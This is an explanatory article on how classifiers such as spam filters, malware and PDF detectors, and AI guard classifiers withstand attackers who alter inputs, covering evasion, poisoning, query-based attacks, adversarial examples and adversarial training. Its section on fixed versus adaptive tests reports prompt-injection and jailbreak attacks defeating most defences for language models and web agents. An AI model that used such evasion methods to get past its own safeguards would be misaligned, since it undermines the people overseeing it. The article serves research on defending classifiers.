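# How classifiers hold up against attackers who change their inputs to avoid detection

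## What it means for an attacker to change inputs strategically

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, as a spam filter sorts email into spam and legitimate mail. Other classifiers sort software into malicious and harmless, or card payments into fraudulent and genuine, and guard classifiers sort the inputs and outputs of AI chatbots into dangerous and acceptable. Most classifiers learn the difference from past examples, which works well unless the people producing the inputs want a particular result. Spammers, fraudsters and malware authors alter what they send until it gets through. Researchers call the study of this contest adversarial machine learning. *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 survey by Biggio and Roli, dates the field's first work to 2004, when two groups showed that a few changes of wording could get spam past simple filters without making it harder to read.

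### How a spam filter decides

A filter reduces each message to features, which are measurable properties such as whether the word "mortgage" occurs or how many links there are. It then computes a score from the features and marks the message as spam if the score passes a threshold. Suppose that in a toy filter "mortgage" adds 5 points, "meeting" subtracts 2, and the threshold is 4. An advertisement for a cheap mortgage scores 5 and goes to the spam folder, while a note about a meeting with the mortgage adviser scores 3 and reaches the inbox.

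Real filters learn their points from training data, a collection of correctly labelled messages. In the usual procedure, described in *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), a learning algorithm adjusts the filter until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. The developers then measure the filter's accuracy on test data, a separate labelled collection not used in training.

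The filter can mark a harmless message as spam (a false positive) or let spam through (a missed attack, or false negative). Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases missed attacks. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, points out that a missed attack is a slight irritation, while a false positive may be an important letter that the recipient never sees. Where the score is a probability, how much worse a false positive is than a missed attack determines the right threshold. One early filter that Fawcett mentions blocked a message only at a probability of .999, which suits someone who considers losing one real message as bad as receiving 999 pieces of spam. If a false positive is ten times as bad as a missed attack, the ratio Fawcett uses for illustration, the threshold drops to about .91. A higher threshold helps the spammer, who has less to disguise. If the toy filter's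 threshold were 6, the mortgage advertisement would get through unchanged.

Papernot and colleagues explain that testing also assumes that the training data, the test data and the mail that arrives after deployment all come from the same statistical distribution, and that most attacks work by breaking this assumption. Accuracy is also an average over the inputs that usually occur. A filter can therefore score close to 100 per cent while being wrong about every message of some very rare kind, and an attacker can send only messages of that kind.

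### Evasion, poisoning and drift

Evasion means changing the input to a trained classifier so that the classifier gives the wrong answer. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) gives an example from Gmail. A spammer noticed that if the same attachment part appeared several times in an email, Gmail displayed only the last one. The spammer then filled an earlier part with the names of reputable web domains, which the filter would count even though readers couldn't see them.

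Poisoning means tampering with the training data so that the classifier learns to make errors. Bursztein reports that between late November 2017 and early 2018, spammers made at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's filter by reporting masses of spam as "not spam". In the terminology of NIST (2025), the US standards agency, poisoning happens at the training stage and evasion happens after deployment. They need different remedies. A mail provider can reduce poisoning by limiting how many training examples any one user contributes, but that does nothing about evasion, which works even on a filter trained on clean data.

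Mail also changes for reasons unrelated to filters. In April 2003, a lot of spam advertised playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted". The campaign soon died down, and Fawcett notes that few of its characteristic words remained useful as signs of spam. Fragments such as "v.ia.g.ra", by contrast, appeared because filters had begun to look for the intact word. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues call changes like the playing-card campaign intrinsic drift, and changes caused by the deployed model itself performative drift. The second term comes from a wider literature on predictions that influence what they predict, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner survey in *Performative Prediction* (2023).

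The obvious remedy for drift is to retrain on recent mail, which is roughly enough when the changes have nothing to do with the filter. But spammers adapt to each retrained filter, so retraining itself changes the next batch of mail. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) made this point against the drift-tolerant learning methods of its day, which allowed the data to change over time but not in response to the classifier.

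Telling the two apart from the data alone is hard. Gower-Winter and colleagues propose classifying part of the incoming stream by an arbitrary pattern, reversing the pattern at intervals, and checking whether the inputs shift in response. On simulated streams, this method detected all but the weaker effects, with false alarms in at most a fifth of runs. A mail provider using it would have to misfile some real mail on purpose.

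### The attacker's choice as a formula

Spammers want to sell something, and most disguises make the selling harder. Dalvi and colleagues turned this into mathematics. Write x for the original message, x′ for an altered version and C(x′) for the classifier's answer on the altered version. The attacker then picks

the x′ that maximises U(C(x′)) − W(x, x′).

U is the attacker's utility, a number for how much the attacker values an outcome. W is the cost of change, which is whatever the attacker spends or loses by turning x into x′. It is zero if the message is unchanged. The attacker's best response to that classifier is the x′ with the largest U − W.

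Suppose an advertisement that gets past the toy filter is worth 10 units to the spammer and a blocked one is worth nothing. The spammer has three ways to get the message through. Hiding the word "meeting" in white text lowers the score to 3 and takes effort worth 1 unit, for a net gain of 9. Writing "m0rtgage" lowers the score to 0 but puts off some customers; if that loses 4 units, the net gain is 6. Deleting the offer leaves nothing for the reader to buy, so the spammer loses all 10 units and gains nothing. Hiding the word has the highest net gain, so it is the spammer's best response.

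If the filter now ignores hidden text, the spammer switches to the misspelling and still makes 6. If it also corrects misspellings, the only change that still works destroys the sale, so the spammer has no reason to make it. The filter can deter the spammer without being right about every possible message, as long as the cheapest disguise that works costs at least as much as getting through is worth. In Dalvi and colleagues' general version of this rule, the attacker alters the message only if the cheapest successful change costs less than the difference in utility between getting through and being caught.

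In this example, the exact spelling of "mortgage" is a surface feature, meaning a property that predicts the class in past data but that an attacker can change with little loss to the attack. The offer itself is not a surface feature. The same distinction applies to malware. Biggio and Roli observe that a malware author has to keep the program's harmful function intact but can pad the file with instructions that never run.

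The formula requires numbers that a defender rarely has. Dalvi and colleagues assume that each side knows the other's utilities and costs. They admit this is unlikely in practice, but suggest that each side can usually make a rough guess. There is some evidence that attackers respond to incentives as the formula implies. When the price of bitcoin rose above $10,000 in late 2017, Bursztein saw a surge of attempts to hijack Google's cloud computers for mining, through stolen credit cards, phishing and abuse of free accounts. Mining on those machines was normally unprofitable, but the higher price had made it worthwhile.

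### An attacker who gains from any error

Much of the research since 2014, when it became widely known that tiny changes to an image could make a neural network mislabel it, assumes a harsher opponent. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, set out the standard version. Let y be the correct label of an input x, f the classifier, and ℓ a loss that equals 1 when the classifier is wrong and 0 when it is right. The worst-case attacker picks

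the δ in Δ that maximises ℓ(y, f(x + δ)).

Here δ is the change to the input, and Δ is the perturbation set, which contains the changes that the defence assumes an attacker can make. For images, Δ might contain every alteration that shifts each pixel's value by at most some small amount. This attacker succeeds if the classifier makes any mistake. The attacker can make any change in Δ without penalty, but no others.

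The worst-case attacker is a special case of the spammer in the previous formula, who maximizes utility minus cost. Its utility equals the classifier's loss, and W is zero inside Δ and infinite outside it. This case makes two assumptions that are easy to confuse, one about what the attacker wants and one about what changes cost. Ehrenberg and colleagues relax only the first. Their "strategic" attacker chooses from the same Δ but values some errors more than others. For example, someone who tampers with road signs gains more from turning "stop" into "yield" than from turning "no left turn" into "right turn only". Dalvi and colleagues relax both assumptions, so their attacker also weighs the cost of each change.

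For spam the worst-case picture is plainly too harsh. A worst-case attacker would be as pleased to see a wedding invitation in the spam folder as a mortgage advertisement in the inbox, and most spammers would not care about the invitation. (Some attackers do want false positives. Bursztein describes people who abuse reporting tools to get a competitor's content penalised.)

A game is zero-sum when whatever one player gains the other loses, as it is between a classifier and a worst-case attacker. The spammer's game is non-zero-sum because the lost invitation hurts its recipient without helping the spammer, and the effort of disguising a message is a loss to the spammer that benefits nobody.

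A defence that holds against the worst-case attacker over Δ also holds against every other attacker who stays within Δ, so the defender doesn't need to know what attackers want. But the defender may lose accuracy by preventing errors that no attacker would try to cause. The guarantee also doesn't cover changes outside Δ, which real attackers have no particular reason to avoid.

### How new is a new attack?

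Spammers have repeatedly made changes outside the set that filter makers expected. According to Biggio and Roli, they began by misspelling suspicious words and adding innocent ones. In 2005 they started putting the whole message in an attached image, where text filters could not read it. Filter makers responded by keeping fingerprints of known spam images and using software that extracts text from images. Spammers then added random noise to the images, which defeated both methods.

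These attacks differ greatly in how new they are, though people might call any of them a new attack. Another advertisement that misspells its words in the usual way is a new instance of a known method. The noisy picture is an unseen variant, a modified form of a method that spammers had already used against filters. The first picture spam belonged to a new attack family, a general method that spammers had not used against filters before.

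Bursztein divides hostile inputs into "mutated" versions of known attacks and "zero-day" inputs that nobody has seen before, with no separate category for new instances. This makes sense for someone running a mail service, because a working filter catches most new instances. Researchers need the separate category because many experiments test little else. If a researcher shuffles a collection of known attacks, trains on most of it and tests on the rest, almost everything in the test is a new instance. A filter could therefore score 99 per cent on such a test in 2004 and still catch no picture spam in 2005.

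The line between a variant of a known attack and a new family of attacks is not sharp. The Gmail trick with the invisible attachment relied on a quirk that no filter had allowed for, yet Bursztein classes it as a variation on keyword stuffing, one of the oldest methods. How new an attack is also doesn't determine how hard it is to catch. A variant that disturbs every feature a particular filter uses will be as hard for that filter to detect as a new family. A claim that a defence generalises to new attacks therefore means little unless the reader knows what was in the training data and how much the test attacks had in common with it.

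### Fixed tests and adaptive tests

The usual measure of a defence is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. Evading the classifier may not be enough to achieve that aim. For example, a message that gets past the filter still fails if it is too garbled for anyone to buy anything from it. In a fixed test, the evaluator runs the defence on attacks collected beforehand. In an adaptive test, the evaluator designs or adjusts the attacks to target that particular defence.

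A test on a fixed collection of altered inputs can understate how often attackers succeed, because each x′ in it was somebody's best response to a different classifier, or to none. An attacker who faces the present classifier can use the old x′ if it works and look for a better one if it doesn't. Given the same options and enough searching, this adaptive attacker will succeed at least as often as the old inputs do. Developers may also unintentionally fit a defence to the collection. If every message in it hides the word "meeting", a filter that learns to discount "meeting" will score perfectly on the test but may miss spam that hides "agenda" instead.

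Studies differ in how much the adaptive attacker knows. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) studies AI agents that browse the web and pop-ups designed to mislead them. Its non-adaptive attacker uses the same default pop-up against every defence. Its adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, including its prompts and decision rules, but not the model's weights, and gets up to ten rounds of trial and error.

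Adaptive attacks can succeed much more often than fixed ones. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the two on defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system will read. On one small language model, the best fixed attack had an average success rate of 21.7 per cent across the defences, and the best adaptive attack had one of 41.8 per cent. On a second model the gap was 11.5 percentage points. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (inputs that get a language model to produce content its makers trained it to refuse). Most of the 12 were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of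 the 12.

Adaptive tests show only what one group of attackers found with the time and computing power it had, so a low success rate may just mean that the search was weak. A high rate can overstate the danger, since it usually leaves out W. Nasr and colleagues give their attacker ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how much work it takes. They add that a defence which falls to a day's work on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors should not count as truly secure. That seems right when the attacker stands to gain a great deal from a single success, but a spammer who earns very little on each message might find a day on a cluster too expensive, unless the disguise it produced also worked on the next million messages.

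## Why classifiers depend on features that attackers can change

A spam filter learns its word scores from past mail, which doesn't show how easily a spammer could add or remove each word. Suppose a filter adds up the scores of the words in a message and classifies any total above 0 as spam. "Free" scores 2.0, "winner" 1.5 and "click" 1.0, so an advertisement containing all three scores 4.5. If the spammer adds "meeting" (-1.8), "thesis" (-1.6) and "regards" (-1.2) at the bottom, the total falls to -0.1 and the message passes with its sales pitch intact. To get through by deletion alone, the spammer would have to remove all three advertising words, since even "click" by itself scores 1.0.

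The scores correctly describe past mail. In naive Bayes, a common type of spam filter, a word's score is roughly the logarithm of how much more often the word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. A score of 2.0 means that "free" was about seven times as common in past spam, and a score of -1.8 means that "meeting" was about six times as common in past legitimate mail. Any learning algorithm that sets the scores uses only the messages and their labels, so the calculation leaves out the attacker's cost of change, W in the previous section's formula. "Meeting" was a good sign of legitimate mail because earlier spammers had no reason to write it. Once a filter treats the word as a sign of legitimate mail, spammers have a reason to add it.

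If developers removed the negative scores, the filter would mark some legitimate mail as spam. For example, a colleague's email that says "Are you free for a meeting about the thesis? Click here for the draft" scores -0.4 and reaches the inbox. Without the negative scores for "meeting" and "thesis", it would score 3.0 and be marked as spam. So a filter that ignores everything a spammer can easily add will also lose some accuracy on mail from people who aren't trying to fool it.

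Shortcut learning is a broader term for this tendency, in which a model solves its training task with whichever signal is easiest to learn, even if that signal has little to do with what the labels mean. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, describe neural networks as predisposed to learn the simplest features that solve the task. Even without an attacker, a shortcut can cause errors if the classifier is used where the signal is missing. A shortcut is also a surface feature if an attacker can easily add or remove the signal.

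### Finding the words by trial and error

The spammer in the example knew the scores, which real mail providers keep secret. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how well an attacker can do without them. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it lets through, and can send any number of test messages to an account behind the filter to see which arrive. Lowd and Meek write the cost of change as a(x), which is zero for the ideal advertisement and rises as the message departs from it. Write c(x) = 1 if the filter blocks x and c(x) = 0 if it doesn't. The cheapest possible evasion then costs

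MAC = min a(x) over all x with c(x) = 0,

where MAC stands for minimal adversarial cost. The attacker succeeds by finding a message that passes and costs at most k times the MAC, for some fixed k. The number of test messages has to stay manageable, which in the theory means that it grows as a polynomial in the number of features and the length of the filter's description, and not exponentially. The attacker doesn't need to reconstruct the whole filter, which makes the problem easier than it sounds.

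Lowd and Meek solved it for linear classifiers, which, like the toy filter, give each feature a weight and add up the results. Suppose first that the features are continuous quantities, and that the cost is

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|,

where xᵃ is the ideal advertisement and aᵢ is the price of moving feature i by one unit. The cheapest evasion then changes a single feature, the one with the most weight per unit of cost. If one feature shifts the score by 3 points for each unit of cost and another by 2, any plan that uses the second gets cheaper by using the first instead.

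To find that feature, the attacker starts from the blocked message and changes its feature values one at a time to match the message that passed. When the filter's decision flips, the feature changed last must have some weight. The attacker adjusts that feature until the message is almost exactly at the filter's threshold, then moves each of the other features until the decision flips again. A feature that flips it after one unit has twice the weight of one that flips it after two. This procedure finds an evasion whose total change is within a factor of 1 + ε of the smallest possible, for any small ε the attacker chooses. Greater precision adds few queries because each search repeatedly halves the remaining range.

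Words are harder for the attacker to work with, because a word is either in the message or not and can't be changed by a small amount. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given word can ever affect the filter's answer is NP-complete, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. An attacker who wants to add or remove as few words as possible can still evade the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes. Their algorithm starts with the message that passed and works back towards the advertisement. It undoes any unnecessary change, then looks for two changes that it can replace with one, and repeats both steps until neither helps.

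Suppose that, in the toy filter, the legitimate message consists of "meeting", "thesis", "regards" and "lunch", and "lunch" scores -0.4. The message scores -5.0 in total. It lacks three of the advertisement's words and has four extra, so it is seven changes away. The spammer adds "free", which raises the score to -3.0, and the message still passes. Adding "winner" and then "click" raises the score to -0.5, and the message passes both times. It also passes without "lunch", at -0.1, but removing any of the other three words then gets it blocked. After seven test messages, the spammer has found the disguise from the start of this section without seeing any scores. If the filter also gave some word a score of -3.0, the spammer would find in the second step that this word can replace both "thesis" and "regards", which cuts the disguise to two words.

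The factor of two comes from this second step. If some passing message needed fewer than half as many changes as the current one, its strongest change would have to lower the score by more than the current message's two weakest changes combined, and the algorithm would already have replaced those two with that one.

Lowd and Meek then tried an optimised version on two spam filters that they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, which the recipients had labelled by hand. One filter used naive Bayes and the other maximum entropy, another way of fitting a linear classifier. Each had almost 290,000 features. The attacker knew far fewer: 23,000 dictionary words, or the 1,000 commonest English words in the training mail, or 1,000 random ones. The filters were strict, with thresholds at which they blocked 10 per cent of the legitimate test mail. (Lowd and Meek think this overstates the real error,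 because the volunteers labelled inconsistently.) For every combination they ran the attack 1,000 times, with these median results:

| Filter | Attacker's words | Words changed | Cost relative to cheapest | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 random | 31 | 1.12 | 23,000 |
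| Maximum entropy | 23,000 dictionary | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 random | 12 | 1.16 | 9,000 |

Even in the worst run, the attacker needed only 1.5 times the minimum amount of change. The maximum-entropy filter was easier to beat because it had more words with very large scores, so a few of them were enough. A random list of 1,000 words worked about as well as the 1,000 most common, so keeping the list of features secret would have done little to protect these filters.

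These figures exclude the 16.3 per cent of naive Bayes runs and 27.6 per cent of maximum-entropy runs in which the attacker never found a first word that changed the filter's answer. Lowd and Meek expect that a real spammer would get past this by starting from a different pair of messages or by altering the subject line as well. A provider might also notice nine thousand test messages sent to one account. But in a linear filter, a good word lowers the spam score of every message that contains it by the same amount, so a spammer who has found good words can reuse them in other advertisements. Lowd and Meek left open how long the words stay good, which depends on how often the provider retrains the filter.

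### Disguising malware that still has to run

In *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, Xu, Qi and Evans (2016) tested whether classifiers more complicated than word filters, working on files that break easily, are harder to fool. They attacked two classifiers of malicious PDF files. PDFrate, which they attacked in an open-source reimplementation, combines 1,000 decision trees that each vote on whether a file is malicious. Its features include the number of fonts, the file size and the positions of objects. Hidost uses a support vector machine, which separates malicious from harmless files with a curved boundary. Its features record whether a file has each of 6,087 paths in the tree of objects that makes up a PDF. Hidost's developers built it to resist evasion, and reported that the most aggressive strategy they could think of worked on only 0.025 per cent of malicious files.

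Xu and colleagues used a random search in place of a human attacker. Their program makes 48 copies of a malicious PDF and randomly alters them by deleting objects, or by inserting or swapping in objects from three harmless PDFs. It opens each copy in a virtual machine with an old version of Adobe's reader, and discards as broken any copy that no longer contacts the same internet addresses as the original. It sends the rest to the classifier, keeps those with the least malicious scores, and alters them again, for up to 20 rounds. Once a series of alterations has worked on one file, the program tries it on others.

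The search succeeded against both classifiers on all 500 files in the experiment. On one desktop computer, it took under six days for PDFrate (an average of 16 minutes a file) and about two days for Hidost (an average of 5 minutes a file). Running the virtual machines took most of that time. Inserting just one page from a harmless document got 155 of the 500 files past PDFrate.

Xu and colleagues examined a malicious PDF whose PDFrate score had dropped from 0.998 to 0.43, below the detection threshold of 0.5, after it was disguised. The increase in fonts, from none to 70, had contributed most to the drop. Most of the malicious PDFs in the training data had no fonts, because malware writers hadn't bothered to include any text, whereas nearly every genuine document has some. So a lack of fonts predicted malware very well, even though the attack didn't depend on it. PDFrate also counts occurrences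 of a keyword that marks JavaScript, the language in which most of these attacks are written, but attackers can leave the keyword out because the targeted PDF reader runs the script without it.

Attackers can evade Hidost by removing things from a malicious file as well as by adding them. The claim that Hidost was robust depended on attackers only being able to add things, because removing something would break the file. Of the 2,859 disguised files that got past Hidost, 2,098 had something removed and still behaved maliciously. The other 761 evaded it by addition alone. Earlier tests had not found such files, but they searched by hand, so their failure was only weak evidence that none existed.

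Disguises made to fool Hidost also fooled PDFrate for 388 of the 500 originals, but disguises made to fool PDFrate also fooled Hidost for only two. Adding pages changes many of the features that PDFrate measures while leaving the paths that matter to Hidost largely alone, whereas rearranging the paths also changes PDFrate's counts. A defender can therefore choose features that are harder to change by accident, even if a search aimed directly at them still succeeds.

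The attacker in these experiments had some advantages. The program received the classifier's numerical score after each attempt, which showed whether an alteration had helped slightly, while Lowd and Meek's spammer learned only whether the message arrived. Xu and colleagues accept that hiding the scores could make their search infeasible. The classifiers also stayed fixed throughout. The 500 files came from an archive of 10,980. Most of the others were excluded because they did not run properly in that particular virtual machine or did not show the network activity that the test relied on. The sample shrank further because Hidost recognised only 502 of the 1,384 working files before anyone had tried to disguise them, although its developers had reported an accuracy above 99.9 per cent. Repacking the files for the experiment may have caused some of those misses. If so, Hidost depended on packaging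 details that a malware author could change unintentionally.

### Malware and phishing detectors since then

*Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, nine years later, most research on PDF malware was still building on the features of PDFrate and Hidost. Several groups had trained more robust classifiers on the same features, but these produced more false positives, and one wrongly flagged 4.96 per cent of harmless files. Liu and colleagues instead built features from what each object in a PDF does and which other objects it refers to. They report that their classifier withstood all of the strongest attacks they tried, with a false-positive rate of 0.07 per cent. That result suggests that the weakness in 2016 lay largely in the features. If a classifier relies on font counts, attackers can still change those counts by adding fonts, even if the learning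 algorithm is more elaborate.

Attackers can disguise Windows malware much as spammers disguise spam with innocent words. A program carries a list of the Windows functions it may call, known as its imports, and many malware detectors examine this list. In *Learning to Look Benign*, Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026) added imports typical of some kind of harmless software, such as office tools, to malware without removing anything. Their detector had caught 87.5 per cent of the malware, but with 20 extra imports per program it caught 30 per cent. They also uploaded altered programs to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many commercial products, and the number of products raising an alarm fell by an average of 54.5 per cent. This drop was proportionally smaller than the laboratory detector's, as one would expect if the commercial products also use evidence other than imports.

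Language models have made it easy to rewrite phishing messages, which are ordinary prose. *SoK: Systematizing Generation, Characteristics, and Defenses in LLM-Generated Phishing* (2025) compares several ways of rewriting the same phishing messages, including synonym replacement and freer rewriting by a language model. The choice of method significantly changed how many messages the detectors caught. With the freer rewriting, the messages that evaded detection tended to emphasize scarcity more ("only two left") and to be less explicit about what the reader should do, though the fraud was the same. Switching to a different language model to write the messages also changed every detector's detection rate, raising some and lowering others. No single style of writing evades every detector, so an attacker would have to try a few against the detector they want to evade.

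### Predictive features that people cannot see

People chose the features in PDFrate and in most early spam filters, while neural networks find their own, for instance from the raw pixels of an image. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that these networks also come to depend on features that attackers can change, so PDFrate's weakness may not simply reflect poor choices by its designers. They studied adversarial examples, which are images that a network mislabels because of tiny changes, and proposed that these changes alter patterns that really do predict the class. Many researchers had previously regarded the errors as malfunctions.

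They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0,

where E stands for the average over the data. It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has made the most damaging change δ in the perturbation set Δ:

E[min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

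A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is useful and non-robust. Which features those are depends on Δ, and therefore on what we assume an attacker can do.

The same test works on the word "meeting". Let spam be +1 and legitimate mail −1, and let f be +1 when the word is absent and −1 when it is present. Suppose half of all mail is spam, and the word occurs in 5 per cent of spam and 30 per cent of legitimate mail. The average of y · f is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 for spam and 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 for legitimate mail, so overall it is 0.25 and the feature is useful. If every spammer adds the word, the average falls to −1 for spam and −0.7 overall. The word is now more common in spam than in legitimate mail, so a filter that relies on it as a sign of legitimate mail would do better without it.

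Ordinary training rewards a feature only for how well it predicts the label, on average, when nobody has altered the inputs. Ilyas and colleagues write that there is "no distinction" between robust and non-robust features when a learning algorithm minimises classification error. The algorithm will use both a dog's ears and a faint pattern in the fur if both help reduce that error. Adversarial training, which a later section covers, changes this by calculating the error after the attacker has made the most damaging change to each input.

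To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which nearly every label looks wrong. They started with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. They would, for example, alter the pixels in a picture of a dog very slightly until an ordinary trained network classified it as a cat, then label it "cat". To a person, the picture still plainly shows a dog. They altered and relabeled the whole training set this way, trained a new network on it, and tested that network on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

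The new network classified 63.3 per cent of the test pictures correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for a network trained on the original pictures. It should have learned nothing useful if the tiny alterations were meaningless quirks of the first network. So the alterations added something to the picture of the dog that real pictures of cats also contain.

In that version the wrong labels were random. In a second version they followed a fixed rule, so that every dog, for example, was labelled a cat. This is a harsher test because the visible features of a dog predict the label "cat" throughout the training set. A network that learns them will call real dogs cats in the test and score worse than chance. The network still got 43.7 per cent right, so it must have relied heavily on the faint features even though plainly visible ones were available. On a simplified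 version of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the network scored 87.9 per cent with random labels and 64.4 per cent with the fixed rule. Crawford and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments in 2026 and got 62.0 and 33.4 per cent.

This would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since both would have learned similar faint features from similar data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the second relabelled collection. When they trained the same types normally, the first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the types that had learned most from that collection. An attacker who can't experiment on a company's classifier can therefore train a substitute and test attacks on it, with a fair chance that the ones that work will also fool the company's classifier.

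### Objections to the image experiment

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that altering a picture to look more like "cat" to a classifier could also add a very faint, visible trace of robust cat features, and that nothing outweighs this trace when the labels are random. Goh trained a simple linear classifier on only ten features, all provably robust to small changes. On the randomly relabelled pictures it reached 23.5 per cent accuracy, well above chance, and more powerful robust features might have raised that figure. On the pictures relabelled by a fixed rule it reached 6.81 per cent, below chance, as expected if the robust features there indicate the wrong class. Robust features may therefore account for part of the 63.3 per cent, so the 43.7 per cent is better evidence. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that this concern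 was one of their main reasons for building the second collection.

Another commentator, Preetum Nakkiran, showed that adversarial examples don't have to use predictive features. He constructed alterations that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way. A new network trained on pictures with these alterations learned almost nothing. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the new network scored 11.3 per cent with random labels and 7.8 per cent with the fixed rule. These alterations seem to be bugs peculiar to one network. Engstrom and colleagues agree that such bugs exist and say they never meant to rule them out, but they claim that fixing the bugs won't be enough.

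How common each kind is depends on how much the attacker may change. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether an alteration that fooled the original also moved the copies' answers. They counted an alteration as mostly a bug if it moved those answers less than a tenth as far as replacing the picture with a real one from the other class would. When the attacker could shift each pixel by at most 3 steps out of 255, 39.6 per cent of successful alterations were mostly bugs, compared with only 0.2 per cent at 8 steps. Many very small attacks therefore exploit flaws particular to one network, while larger ones almost always work on features that other networks share. Attackers outside image research are seldom restricted to invisible changes, which suggests that shared features are the bigger problem there, though Crawford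 and colleagues tested only images.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether the faint, non-robust features should be called useful. They extracted the features that an ordinary network uses and trained models on them in other ways, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture, which needs no labels. Across four learning methods, robust features gave at least 79 per cent of the accuracy that the full CIFAR-10 pictures gave, while non-robust features gave as little as 31 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that the non-robust features are shortcuts that work for one style of learning and carry little information about what is in the picture.

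That seems a fair correction to the word "features", but it doesn't help defenders much, because spam filters and malware detectors mostly learn from labelled examples, and the shortcuts do work in that kind of learning. Li and colleagues cast more doubt on another of the 2019 experiments, in which Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the pictures to contain mainly robust features and found that ordinary training then produced a fairly robust network. Li and colleagues found that little of that robustness remained against stronger attacks. Crawford and colleagues found the same. With changes of up to 8 steps per pixel, a network trained on such pictures got 2.0 per cent right, compared with 61.6 per cent for an adversarially trained network. Removing fragile features from the data does not seem to work, at least by this method, because a new network can form new fragile features from what remains.

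A rival explanation attributes more of the vulnerability to how networks store what they learn. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that attackers exploit superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. The overlap does little harm on normal inputs, where only a few features are active at once. But an attacker can change many unrelated features slightly, and the small amounts of interference add up to a large false signal. In small artificial networks with 100 features and 20 neurons, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition made a network more vulnerable, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. In a full-sized image network, they could test only the effect of adversarial training on superposition. On their account, the relabelled pictures taught the new network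 something because the alterations contain overlapping mixtures of useful features.

The two explanations may fit together. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition? (2026)* proposes that adversarial training makes a network give up its non-robust features, leaving fewer features to store and so less overlap. In an artificial dataset where the researchers had decided in advance which features were fragile, the network dropped exactly those features. Gorton and Lewis say that no explanation of adversarial examples is yet widely accepted, and nobody has found a way to vary superposition directly in a real network, the experiment that would help most to determine how much of the vulnerability superposition causes.

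## Training on known attacks and testing on unknown ones

Adversarial training differs from ordinary training in counting a classifier's errors after an attacker has altered the inputs. In the notation used earlier for the worst-case attacker, developers look for the classifier f that achieves

min over f of E[max over δ in Δ of ℓ(y, f(x + δ))].

The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding, for each input x, the change δ in the perturbation set Δ that causes the largest loss. The outer part is the developer's problem of choosing the classifier with the smallest average loss after those changes. This is called a minimax objective because it minimises a maximum. When ℓ counts mistakes, *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) calls the average loss after the attacker's changes the adversarial error rate.

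### One training step

A classifier with two features, a and b, might compute a + 8b and output "positive" if the total is above zero. Feature b takes smaller values than a, but it predicts the class well, so ordinary training has given it a large weight. A positive input with a = 1 and b = 0.2 scores 2.6.

Suppose Δ contains every change that moves each feature by at most 0.3. The worst change lowers both features by 0.3, to a = 0.7 and b = −0.1, and the score falls to −0.1. The classifier gets this altered input wrong, so the developer updates it. One of the simplest learning rules adds the feature values of a misclassified positive input to the weights, which changes the weight on a from 1 to 1.7 and the weight on b from 8 to 7.9. The altered input then scores 0.4, and the classifier gets it right. Ordinary training would have left the weights unchanged, because the classifier already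 got the unaltered input right. Over many such updates, the weight on a grows and the weight on b shrinks, because the attacker can reverse the sign of b but not of a.

In a neural network nobody can read off the worst change, so developers search for it, usually by projected gradient descent. The gradient ∇L measures how quickly the loss rises as each pixel changes. Starting from a random point in Δ, the search repeats

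x_new = Proj(x_old + α · sign(∇L(x_old, y))),

where α is the size of the step and Proj moves any pixel that has left its permitted range back to the edge. After perhaps ten repetitions, the training program adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss on the altered picture. Then it takes the next pictures and searches again from scratch, because changes that were worst for the old weights may be harmless to the new ones. All this searching makes training roughly ten times as expensive.

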